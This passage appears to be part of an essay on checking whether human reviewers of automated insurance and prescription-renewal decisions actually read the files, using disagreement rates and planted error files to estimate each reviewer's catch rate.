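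Suppose 5% of the software's decisions are wrong, and a reviewer catches 60% of those and wrongly changes 1% of the correct ones. She will disagree with about 4% of all decisions. If she disagrees with only 0.1%, either the software is far better than expected or she is not reading the files, and the rate alone doesn't show which. Reviewers can also disagree too often. In Doctronic's pilot in Utah, a second doctor accepted most of the renewals that the first had put on hold. Setting a target for disagreement would make matters worse, because a reviewer could meet it by changing decisions at random.

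An insurer can measure a reviewer's catch rate more clearly by planting files with known errors in her queue. If she catches 12 out of 20, her catch rate is about 60%, though so few files give only a rough estimate. The insurer has to remove the planted files before they affect a real patient. It should also plant wrong refusals as well as wrong approvals, or she will learn to look only for mistakes that cost the company money. ProPublica reports that Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared. Such a scorecard could also show how many planted errors each doctor had caught, which would be zero for anyone who signs 50 refusals in ten seconds.
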